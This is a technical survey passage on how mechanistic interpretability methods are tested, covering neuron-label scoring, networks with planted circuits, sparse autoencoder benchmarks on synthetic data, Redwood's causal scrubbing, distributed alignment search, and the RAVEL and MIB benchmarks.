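*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses real vision neurons and creates the test images instead. A text-to-image model generates images of the proposed label, and an ordinary image collection serves as the control. One score, the AUC (the AUROC of the earlier section), is the chance that a generated image activates the neuron more than a control image does. The other is the difference in mean activation between the generated and control images, divided by the standard deviation on the control images.

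The correct label is known only for the single-class neurons in the final layer of an image classifier. On these neurons, true labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in four models, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. Kopf and colleagues then scored labels for hidden neurons. Two methods, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, had average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96, while MILAN's were between 0.44 and 0.65. MILAN's labels included "white areas" and "nothing", which are hard for an image generator to draw, and this may explain part of its low score.

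CoSy's success on single-class neurons does not extend to polysemantic ones. Suppose a neuron fires equally on trains and musical instruments, and each appears in 1% of the control images. The label "trains" gets an AUC of about 0.99, because a generated image of a train almost always activates the neuron more than a control image does. The complete label, "trains or musical instruments", gets the same score. CoSy can therefore reject a false label, but it can hardly detect that a label covers only half of what a neuron responds to.

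Researchers still use this benchmark, for instance in *LINE* (2026), a method for labelling vision neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a single description of a polysemantic neuron tends to become vague and predict its activations poorly, and proposes splitting the neuron's behaviour into simpler parts first. A score that is the same for the partial and the complete label can't show whether splitting helps.

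### Networks that contain a chosen algorithm

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The compiler lists the program's steps and computes which values each step can produce. It turns steps that act on one token into neuron layers, and steps that move information between tokens into attention heads. It then puts these components in order, reserves separate directions for each variable and writes the weights.

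One such program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", a neuron layer marks each token that is an "x", which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages these marks over all positions up to the current one, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. We know the right explanation of each component because the compiler built the component to carry out that step.

These networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a direction, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the variables into fewer dimensions. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network was almost always right, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original had a separate dimension for each position a number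 could move to, but the compressed network seemed to store the position as one number. The compiler's description therefore no longer exactly fit the compressed network.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead train an ordinary network to follow the program. They extend an earlier method, interchange intervention training, which uses the swaps from the audit of GPT-2 XL as a training signal:

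1. Assign each step of the program to a component of the network, either an attention head or a neuron layer, and leave some components spare.
2. Draw two inputs, a base *b* and a source *s*.
3. Run the program on *b*, but give one step the value it takes on *s*. Make the same swap in the matching component of the network, and adjust the weights so that the two outputs agree.
4. Run the network on *b*, but give a spare component its value on *s*. Adjust the weights so that the output stays correct for *b*.
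5. Run the network on *b* without any swap, and adjust the weights so that it gives the right answer.

The fourth step is new. Without it, spare components can affect the calculation unnoticed. Suppose the program computes 3*x* + 2 and the assigned component does so correctly, but one spare component adds *x* to the output and another subtracts it. The two cancel, so the network passes steps 3 and 5, yet swapping either spare component changes the answer. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without the fourth step, several spare components affected the output. With it, they trained 16 networks until every swap on held-out inputs gave the right result, and later extended the collection to 86.

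One weakness of this ground truth is that whether a component belongs to the planted mechanism can depend on the kind of ablation. Setting some spare components to zero, instead of swapping them, did affect the output. This can happen because the fourth step lets a spare component contribute a value that is the same for every input. Replacing spare components with their average had no such effect.

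A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a task. To score a proposed circuit, the researchers compare its connections with the planted ones. If 10 of a network's 100 connections belong to the planted circuit, and a method proposes 12, of which 9 are right, it has found 90% of the true connections and wrongly included 3 of the other 90, or 3.3%. Each method has a setting that controls how many connections it includes. For every value of that setting, the researchers plot the percentage of true connections found against the percentage of false ones included. The area under the resulting curve is 1 for a method that ranks every true connection above every false one, and about 0.5 for guessing.

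Gupta and colleagues used this score to compare five circuit-finding methods on the 16 networks. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, did best overall. Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to keep, did significantly worse (*p* ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which treated published human analyses as the correct answers, had found little difference between these two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, did poorly, but a version that combines gradients from several points between two inputs did about as well as ACDC. On one network, ACDC did worse than every method except basic edge attribution patching, and the researchers had not worked out why.

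The networks are small and each performs one task, so they have too few features for a useful test of SAEs.

### Known concepts in superposition

To test SAEs, researchers use artificial activations or toy models in which they know every concept's direction. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They trained several types of SAE, each with room for 3,200 features. Three types explained 67% to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the true directions. A fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of features per input, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. The true directions could therefore be recovered in that version, and good reconstruction did not show that an SAE had found them.

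Even a recovered direction may not have the effect its label implies. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy model to store 32 concepts in eight hidden units. The model represented 22 of them well and dropped the other ten. Bal then trained SAEs on the hidden activations and matched each concept with the SAE feature whose direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to the concept's own direction. A concept counted as recovered if this similarity was at least 0.90.

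To test a match, Bal presented the concept alone, set the matching SAE feature to zero and rebuilt the toy model's output:

ablation specificity = (drop in the output for this concept) / (average absolute change in the outputs for the others)

If the concept's output falls by 0.5 and the other outputs change by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 100. A value near 1 means that removing the feature affects the concept's output about as much as the others. To measure steering specificity, Bal forced the feature on when the concept was absent and compared the rise in the concept's output with the changes in the other outputs.

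Bal compared a good SAE, which keeps four features per input, with a worse one, which keeps 13.

| | Good SAE | Worse SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts recovered by direction, of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered, but the matching feature never fires | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |
| Median steering specificity | 38 | 17 |

(The abstract gives a much higher failure rate, up to 77%, from an earlier run. That figure counts 17 of all 22 best matches in the worse SAE, and only one of the 17 had reached the 0.90 threshold.)

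The five failures have the same cause. The toy model stored some concepts in pairs that point in opposite directions, so that positive values on an axis meant one concept and negative values the other. In the good SAE, a single feature matched both concepts of one such pair, with a similarity of almost exactly 1 to each, ignoring sign. It fired on every sample of the first concept, with an ablation specificity of 535. It never fired on the second, because SAE features can't take negative values, so setting the feature to zero changed nothing and the specificity for that concept was 0.

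However, these features passed the steering test. When Bal forced the same feature to a negative value, the second concept's output rose, with a specificity of 310. Someone monitoring this feature would never see the second concept, but could still produce it by making the feature negative, which the SAE never does. Part of the problem is that the matching rule ignored the sign of the similarity. A rule that kept the sign would have rejected the match, because the similarity was nearly −1.

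These numbers come from one toy model and one training run per SAE. Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, with a threshold lowered to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and the matching feature failed to fire for one of them. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Whether planted mechanisms are too clean

The main objection to all these benchmarks is that planted mechanisms are cleaner than learned ones. Researchers can't be sure which algorithm a network has learned through ordinary training, but if they force it to use a particular one, they can't be sure that it resembles an ordinary network. Even limited training changed the mechanism in the compressed sorting network, which shows how hard it is to avoid this choice.

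Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that their networks are realistic. The weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks, and ACDC's behavior on normally trained networks is closer to its behavior on theirs than to its behavior on compiled ones. Their main reply, though, is that a method that fails on these simple networks will not give faithful results on large language models. Lindner and colleagues likewise call tests on compiled networks a minimum bar.

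The reply is convincing when a method fails because the task is hard, but less so when the failure comes from how the network was made. The networks in InterpBench have very small gradients, possibly because training continued until every swap worked. This could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly there, and those methods might do better on ordinary networks. A failure therefore counts against a method only after someone has checked that planting the algorithm didn't cause it. Success proves less than such a failure, because a method that handles one small algorithm may fail on a network that runs thousands at once.

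More realistic artificial data can answer part of the objection. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations with 768 dimensions from 16,384 known concepts. Some concepts are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Many form hierarchies, such as "golden retriever" under "dog" under "animal", in which a specific concept can be active only when the more general one is. The standard test trains SAEs with 4,096 features, because real SAEs probably also have fewer features than the model has concepts.

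SAEs behaved on these data much as they do on language models. The type that identified concepts best and the type that reconstructed best each did poorly at the other task. Allowing more active features raised recall and lowered precision. The best SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while supervised probes for the 4,096 most common concepts reached 0.974. Researchers had also seen this gap in real models. The probes' success shows that the data contained the information needed to identify these concepts.

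As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between directions in the artificial data, the SAE that was best at reconstruction explained more of the variance but identified fewer of the true concepts, which a test on a language model could not have shown. The SAE was using accidental overlaps to rebuild the activations.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that if SAEs fail on a benchmark where every concept is a direction by design, they have little hope of working on language models. The result shows that SAEs can fail even when every concept is a simple direction, so concepts that are not simple directions, which some critics blame, cannot be the only cause of SAE failures. But part of the failure comes from the researchers deliberately giving the SAE only a quarter as many features as there are concepts. This shortage would matter less if real models had fewer concepts than the researchers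 assume. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of concepts or amount of overlap, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to test benchmarks. It trains SAEs on the artificial activations and scores them on common tests, such as how well a few features predict a concept. It then compares these scores with how well the SAEs recover the known concepts. This lets researchers check a test before relying on it for a real model.

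SynthSAEBench addresses the objection only for features. A random generator produces its activations, and no network computes anything from them, so it cannot test an explanation of how several components work together. The RAVEL and MIB benchmarks instead use ordinary trained language models, whose mechanisms are realistic but not fully known.

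## Causal scrubbing of a network that checks brackets

Most of the tests so far examine one neuron or feature at a time. An explanation of a mechanism also has to specify which parts use which results, and it can be wrong as a whole even if each part looks right alone. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test a whole explanation at once and give it a single score. Redwood tried the method on a small network that judges whether brackets balance.

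### Swaps that should change nothing

A hypothesis here consists of a simpler computation with steps a person can understand, and a map from each step to a part of the network, such as an attention head. The map implies that if a step has the same result on two inputs, the matching part's activations on those inputs are interchangeable, but it does not specify how the activations represent that result. Parts without a matching step should be irrelevant, so their activations could come from any input.

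Causal scrubbing makes all of these swaps in the same run:

1. Draw a random input, the reference, and note its right answer.
2. Start at the output. For each part that feeds into it and has a matching step, draw another input on which that step has the same result as on the reference.
3. Use the new input as the reference for that part, and repeat step 2 for the parts that feed into it, until you reach the network's input.
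4. Take the activations of irrelevant parts from unrelated random inputs.
5. Compute the output from the substituted activations and compare it with the right answer for the original reference.

The researchers repeat this for many references and average the loss. The score is

performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The shuffled loss is what remains after randomly reassigning the network's outputs to other inputs.

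Redwood prefers to replace activations with ones from other inputs, rather than with zeros or averages, because an irrelevant part may still need to take ordinary values. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* describes a hypothetical network with a backup module that runs only when the main module is inactive. Zeroing the main module activates the backup, so the main module looks useless. Replacing the main module's activation with one from another input damages the output, which shows that the network was using that module.

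### Three dice

Readers can work out a version of Redwood's illustration by hand. A network receives three dice rolls and should output "yes" if either of the first two is above 3. Part A turns on if the first die is above 3, part B turns on if the second is, and part C computes something from the third. Part D outputs "yes" if A or B is on, and does not use C.

We first test the true hypothesis on the reference (5, 2, 6), for which the right answer is "yes". For A, we draw another roll whose first die is above 3, such as (4, 1, 1). Under this hypothesis, A depends only on the first die, so we keep the 4 and take the other two dice from a random roll. A stays on. For B, we draw a roll whose second die is 3 or less, such as (6, 3, 5), and B stays off. C gets a random roll. D still outputs "yes", and the same procedure gives the right answer for every other reference.

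Suppose somebody believes that D copies A and that B is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing then takes B's activation from a random roll. If A is on, the answer is right whatever B is. If A is off, the right answer depends on B, and a random B matches the real one half the time. The network is therefore right on 75% of references. Shuffled outputs would be right 62.5% of the time, because three quarters of the answers are "yes".

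| Hypothesis | Right answers | Performance recovered, using accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for above 3, B tests for above 3 | 100% | 100% |
| A tests for above 2, B tests for above 3 | 87.5% | 67% |
| A tests for above 3, B is irrelevant | 75% | 33% |

The hypothesis in the middle row has the right structure but the wrong threshold. It allows a roll of 3 to replace a 4, 5 or 6, which sometimes turns A off when it should be on.

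### The bracket network

Redwood's network is a transformer with three layers, each with two attention heads and a neuron layer. It reads up to 40 brackets. It was right on 99.99% of the random sequences used in the tests, of which 26% were balanced.

One way to check a sequence is to read it from right to left and keep track of the depth, adding 1 for each ")" and subtracting 1 for each "(". The sequence is balanced if the depth ends at 0 and never goes below 0. For example, "())(" has two brackets of each kind but is unbalanced, because its last bracket, which is read first, takes the depth to −1.

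Earlier work had led the researchers to believe that the network does something similar. At each position, a "share head" in the first layer computes what share of the brackets from there to the end are open. Neuron layers turn these shares into yes-or-no tests. Two later "count heads" report whether the sequence has equal numbers of both brackets and starts with an open one. A "depth head" in the last layer reports whether the depth is ever negative. (The names are descriptive; Redwood numbers the heads.)

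The table gives the scores for successive versions of this explanation, with a constant guess added for comparison.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Performance recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count heads test only for equal numbers, depth head tests depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Count heads also test the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
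| The 93% version, plus how the depth head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Everything together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Always giving a 26% chance of "balanced" | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |

The first two rows differ because of sequences such as ")(()", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but start with a closing one. The count heads treat these as unbalanced, so replacing a balanced sequence's activations with theirs produced errors. The correction halved the loss on balanced sequences, from 1.31 to 0.65. But the researchers admit that they would not have known from a score of 88% that anything was wrong. They worked out what to correct by looking at the heads' outputs.

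The depth head was harder to explain. The hypothesis allows its input at each position to come from a different sequence, and a sign of imbalance at any one of up to 40 positions can produce the output "unbalanced". The first version of this explanation recovered only 77%, partly because the share head also attends somewhat to brackets before the current position, so it does not compute exactly the share that the researchers had assumed. Adjusting for this raised the score to 84%.

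The full explanation recovers 72% of the loss, which is less than the 87% recovered by a constant guess, as the researchers later pointed out. Even a constant guess scores this high because the baseline shuffles a very confident network's answers, which produces a very large loss of 4.30. The researchers still consider the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed network remains very confident, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss, and they expect that recalibrating its probabilities would make it much better than the constant guess. Its accuracy of 82% also beats the 74% from always answering "unbalanced". The explanation therefore captures part of the mechanism, but the 72% is not a reliable measure of how much.

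### Induction heads

Redwood also tested a popular explanation of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Dursley" and later "Durs", an induction head helps the model predict "ley". According to this explanation, a head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position. The position of the first "ley" then holds a record that "urs" came before it. At the second "urs", the induction head looks for a position with such a record, finds the first "ley" and copies it.

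*Causal Scrubbing: Results on Induction Heads* (2022) tests this on a language model with two attention layers and no neuron layers. Giving the induction heads activations from other text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the score is the share of this difference that a hypothesis recovers. The researchers separately tested what the head searches for (the query), what it compares this with at each earlier position (the key) and what it copies (the value). The usual account recovered 51% for the query, 79% for the key and 90% for the value, but only 35% for all three together, so testing only the value would have made the account seem nearly right.

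In the real model, the induction heads also used information from other first-layer heads and compared up to three consecutive tokens instead of one. A hypothesis that included these effects recovered 91%, partly because it left several first-layer heads untouched. The researchers preferred a hypothesis that recovered only 86% but was more informative, since it specified that three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token.

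### False hypotheses that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tests the method on small computations whose correct explanation is known. One adds four digits in a fixed order. Among 24 hypotheses about the order, the correct one had no loss, and hypotheses further from the correct order generally had higher loss.

But a wrong hypothesis can pass when errors cancel. Suppose the inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the right answer is 1 if the two bits differ. A bad network always returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. Somebody proposes that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing keeps the second bit and randomises the first, but the network is still right half the time, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the network's accuracy.

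The same thing can happen with a network that does better than chance. In another example, the task is to add some numbers, the last of which is either 1 or −1, and the network's total is always 2 too high. A false hypothesis treats the last number as irrelevant. After scrubbing, the error is 0 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the average error is still 2. *Practical Pitfalls* recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs, which would expose both cases. Redwood used the average because a network's outputs contain noise, and a researcher may want to explain why the network performs well without explaining the noise.

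Scrubbing can make a network look better than it is. In the bracket study, the researchers split the depth head's input at each position into components and took each from a different sequence. These extra swaps should have lowered the score, but they raised it from 77% to 84%. Some sequences contain a sign of imbalance at a position that passes the depth test, and mixing components from several sequences weakened that sign. The researchers rejected the improvement as unjustified.

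Redwood proposed letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis, for example by requiring that those components come from the same sequence. If the additions change the score a lot, the hypothesis has left out something important. In this case, the opponent could bring the score back down to 77%. Redwood had no general solution for an opponent who divides the network into parts that do not fit the original hypothesis.

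A vague hypothesis passes even more easily. Under a hypothesis that every detail of every part's activation matters, no swaps are allowed, so the score is 100%. A hypothesis that treats a large part of the network as one step, such as "sorts the list", will pass whichever sorting algorithm the network uses. A hypothesis that breaks one algorithm into several steps and maps each to a part of the network can fail, so a score means little unless we know how detailed the hypothesis was.

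Results also depend on the inputs. *Practical Pitfalls* describes a network that tests whether 1/*x* < 1/*y* and a hypothesis that it tests whether *x* > *y*. The two tests always agree for digits from 1 to 9, so scrubbing on those digits would never reveal that they disagree when *x* = 1 and *y* = −1. Likewise, the bracket scores apply only to random sequences, because Redwood left out the deliberately difficult ones on which the network often performed poorly. Some claims can't be tested because the dataset has no second input with the required property.

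### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a more general account of when a simple computation correctly describes a network, which they call causal abstraction. Let τ translate the network's activations into the values of the steps. For any intervention *i* on the network, there is a matching intervention τ(*i*) on the simpler computation. The description is correct if, for every *i*,

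τ(network after *i*) = simpler computation after τ(*i*)

In the dice example, forcing A on makes the network output "yes". Setting the step "the first die is above 3" to true must make the simpler computation output "yes" too.

Specifying τ for every part is hard, so in practice researchers use interchange interventions and compare only the final outputs, as in the audit of GPT-2 XL. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the simpler computation give the same answer. Both this test and causal scrubbing check only outputs, so they can accept a description with invented steps that never affect the answer.

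The two tests can disagree. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should not change the answer, while an interchange test also makes swaps that should change it. Suppose someone claims that A, B and C in the dice network each carry the entire roll, and that D takes the majority of the answers from these three copies. Under this claim, every detail of every part matters, so scrubbing makes no swaps and the claim passes. An interchange test can run the network on (5, 2, 6) with A's activation from (1, 2, 6). If the claim were right, the network would answer "yes", because two of the three copies still give that answer. But A and B are now both off, so the network answers "no". The interchange test also compares answers one input at a time, so the hypothesis about the wrong bit would score 50% instead of 100%.

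Causal scrubbing is stricter than an ordinary interchange test in one respect. If two later heads read the same earlier head, scrubbing can give each of them that head's activation from a different input, while an ordinary interchange gives both the same activation. Scrubbing can therefore reject a description that an interchange test accepts. But it takes more computation, because the number of paths through a hypothesis can grow exponentially with its size. A single run testing the full bracket hypothesis already combined up to 51 inputs.

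### Use since 2022

Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after the study, partly because of its results. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that its main contribution was negative and that few people had built on it. He still thought the score was the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation accounts for, but he had also written of the percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". He came to doubt that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of realistic models, and he recommended judging methods by whether they help with a practical task.

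The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) names causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate causal claims. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes causal scrubbing formally for networks used in biostatistics. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) uses the name for a simpler test, which keeps one region's activations from a chosen recording and fills in the rest from a random one, with no hypothesis about what each part computes.

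Causal scrubbing's most lasting influence may be on how researchers ablate components. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), it made replacing a component's activations with those from other inputs a common alternative to replacing them with an average. It also inspired ACDC, the circuit-finding method tested on InterpBench. ACDC doesn't need a detailed hypothesis to start from.

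Many researchers now test specific claims with interchange interventions, often on learned directions instead of whole heads. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the instructions for agents that test explanations suggest activation patching, mean ablation and interchange interventions, but not causal scrubbing. These tests usually cover one component or variable at a time, so they take less compute but do not produce a score for the whole explanation.

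## Finding a concept spread across many neurons: the RAVEL and MIB benchmarks

Swapping whole neurons between two inputs can make a true claim look false, because the concept may lie along a direction that involves many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which direction to swap. The benchmarks RAVEL and MIB use swaps of this kind to compare DAS with other ways of locating a concept.

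### Swapping along a direction

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has two hidden neurons. It receives two inputs, *p* and *q*, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It answers "true" when its output is above zero:

neuron 1 = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

neuron 2 = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

output = neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1.8

Suppose somebody claims that neuron 1 carries *p*. To test this, we run the network on *p* = 0, *q* = 1 (the base) and set neuron 1 to the value it takes on *p* = 1, *q* = 1 (the source). If the claim is right, the network should now output "true".

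| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base, neuron 1 from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base, direction for *p* from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The swap of neuron 1 fails because *p* affects both neurons. But the weighted sum 0.94 × neuron 1 + 0.34 × neuron 2 always equals *p*, so this direction carries *p* exactly. To swap it alone, let *u* be the direction, scaled to length 1, and let *h*(*b*) and *h*(*s*) be the activations on the base and the source. The new activations are

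*h*(*b*) + (*u* · *h*(*s*) − *u* · *h*(*b*)) *u*

In the example, the value along *u* is 0 for the base and 1 for the source, so the swap adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base activations. It leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged.

In a real layer, nobody knows the direction in advance. DAS searches for it as follows:

1. Write the explanation as a short program with an intermediate variable, such as *p*, and choose a layer and a number *k* of directions to swap.
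2. Start with a random rotation of the layer's activations. This gives as many new coordinates as there are neurons, each a weighted sum of the neurons.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, rotate both sets of activations, and copy the first *k* coordinates from the source to the base. Then undo the rotation and let the network finish.
4. Make the matching swap in the program, and adjust the rotation so that the network's answer moves towards the program's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
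5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with many pairs of inputs.

The score is interchange accuracy, as in tests of causal abstraction, but with rotated coordinates in place of whole neurons. For *n* pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*,

interchange accuracy = (1/*n*) Σ [network(*b*, *k* coordinates from *s*) = program(*b*, variable from *s*)]

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. Researchers originally had to try several values of *k* by hand, but a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Boundless DAS, learns how many coordinates to swap.

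### What a perfect accuracy leaves open

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on small networks that compare two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their program checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS found directions for these two results with an accuracy of up to 1.00, while guessing gives about 0.5. A search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60, and replacing the learned directions with the closest single neurons gave 0.73. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the same data that DAS had learned from, so they are somewhat too high.

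A second experiment shows that a description can be wrong even when its accuracy is perfect. It used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, where the two differ by one word ("taxi" in one and "car" in the other, for example). DAS found directions that seemed to carry the relation between the two words, with an accuracy of 1.00. But a second rotation within those directions made it possible to swap the identity of one word on its own, with an accuracy of 0.97 or 0.98. The directions therefore held the two words, which later layers could still compare. In the equality network, the same kind of swap was accurate only half the time, so its directions did hold the result of a comparison.

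As a control, the researchers also ran DAS on untrained networks that solve the equality task no better than chance. It could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. With enough random neurons, some combination will happen to push the answer the right way. Language models also have wide layers, so DAS may find directions that can control an answer but that the model doesn't normally use to produce it.

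### One city, several attributes

Changing a group of neurons that encodes a city's continent should not change the model's answer about the city's language. The basic form of DAS does not train for this. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL* to test for it, using 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, and sets of verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type of entity has at least four attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

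Suppose a method proposes that some directions encode a city's continent. The source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city", and the swap happens at the last token of the city's name.

| Base prompt | Normal answer | Correct answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the continent of | Europe | Asia |
| People in Paris speak | French | French |

If the second answer changes to "Japanese", the directions also carry the language. The benchmark therefore has two scores, which it averages:

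Cause = share of swaps after which the target attribute has the source's value

Iso = share of swaps after which another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

For example, if the continent changes correctly in 90% of swaps, the language stays correct in 60% and the country stays correct in 40%, then Cause is 0.9, Iso is 0.5 and the final score is 0.7. A swap that transfers everything about Tokyo would score 1 for Cause and 0 for Iso, and a swap that changes nothing would score the reverse. Both average 0.5, so a score near 0.5 shows little or no separation between the continent and the other attributes.

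Huang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 2 7B, once with entities that were not in the training data and once with new prompt wordings. They also trained a version of DAS to change the target attribute and preserve the others at the same time.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| DAS trained on both goals | 60.1% | 65.6% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Mask over neurons, trained on both goals | 53.7% | 53.9% |
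| Mask over neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Swapping all activations | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5% | 39.1% |

(A mask is a learned choice of which neurons to swap. "Neuron" here, and in MIB, means one number in the running list that the model keeps for each token, not a unit inside a neuron layer.)

DAS beats the mask over neurons, which suggests that the attributes lie along directions that do not line up with single neurons. Its best version needed to swap only about 4% of the dimensions. But the ranking partly reflects how the methods were trained. DAS and the masks were trained on swaps, which the test also uses, while the researchers chose the SAE features with a classifier trained without swaps. The SAE's reconstruction errors can also affect its score.

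Every method had trouble separating some attributes. The directions that ordinary DAS found for the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Training on both goals largely fixed this, but even that version could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, and the other supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs. The most likely reason is that the model itself links these attributes. If so, no method can reach 100%, and nobody knows the highest possible score, so RAVEL is better for ranking methods than for judging a single one. The researchers also looked for attributes only at the last token of the name, so a method could miss information that the model stores elsewhere.

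### Two tracks for language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods on the same models and data. Its four main tasks are choosing the right name in a sentence about two people, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a network trained to contain a known circuit. Researchers can submit methods to a public leaderboard, which scores them on hidden test data.

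The first track scores methods that find circuits. A method ranks the connections in a model, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on, up to all of them. The remaining connections get their values from an input with a different answer. Let *m* be the model's preference for the right answer over that other answer. For a circuit *C*,

faithfulness *f* = (*m* of *C* − *m* with no connections) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with no connections)

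If the full model's preference is 4, the preference with no connections is 0 and the circuit's is 3, then *f* is 0.75. A second circuit might leave out components that normally hold the answer back, and reach a preference of 5. Its *f* is 1.25. Whether this is better depends on the purpose, so the track has two scores. With *k* for the share of connections kept,

performance ratio = area under *f* as *k* goes from 0 to 1 (higher is better)

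distance from the model = area under |1 − *f*| over the same range (lower is better)

The first measure rewards the circuit that scores 1.25, and the second penalises it for departing from the model. For the network with a known circuit, the score instead measures how well the method ranks true connections above false ones, as in InterpBench.

The best method overall was the averaged-gradient version of edge attribution patching, which had also done well on InterpBench. The circuits it found had a distance from the model of between 0 and 0.22 on all the tasks, against about 0.7 for random circuits. Measuring the effect of each connection exactly did not always beat estimating it. On the task with two names, exact measurement had a distance of 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen. On the known circuit, where higher scores are better, it scored 0.28, against 0.44 for a random ranking. This may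 be partly because the method is slow, so Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples, and partly because it tests connections one at a time, which can miss redundant ones.

MIB's second track scores methods that locate a variable. Each entry must supply a way to convert activations into features and back, and identify which features encode the variable. For two-digit addition, the proposed variable is whether the model carries a one. With "17 + 25" as the base and "30 + 47" as the source, only the base needs a carry. If the entry has identified the right features, replacing their values in the base run with those from the source run should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. Most tasks are scored by interchange accuracy. The track also includes three of RAVEL's city attributes.

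The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the layers of Llama-3.1 8B. "Answer position" is the position of the correct option in a question about colours.

| Method | Answer position | Continent | Country | Language | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 |
| Mask over neurons | 66 | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 |
| Mask over SAE features | 58 | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 |
| Mask over principal components | 53 | 62 | 48 | 53 | 37 |
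| Swapping all activations | 46 | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 |

DAS did best almost everywhere, and SAE features did no better than plain neurons. This comparison is fairer to SAEs than RAVEL's, because the same kind of mask, trained on swaps, chose both the neurons and the SAE features. The mask could also select several features at once, so an SAE was not penalized just for spreading a concept over a few features. However, the benchmark covers only variables that researchers had already thought of, and people mostly use SAEs to discover concepts that nobody has listed. The result is therefore evidence against using SAE features to locate known variables, but weaker evidence about their use in discovery.

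The low scores for the carry are harder to interpret. In Gemma, every method scored at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that no set of directions captures. A failure of DAS can therefore mean that the explanation is false or that the search was too narrow.

### Later submissions

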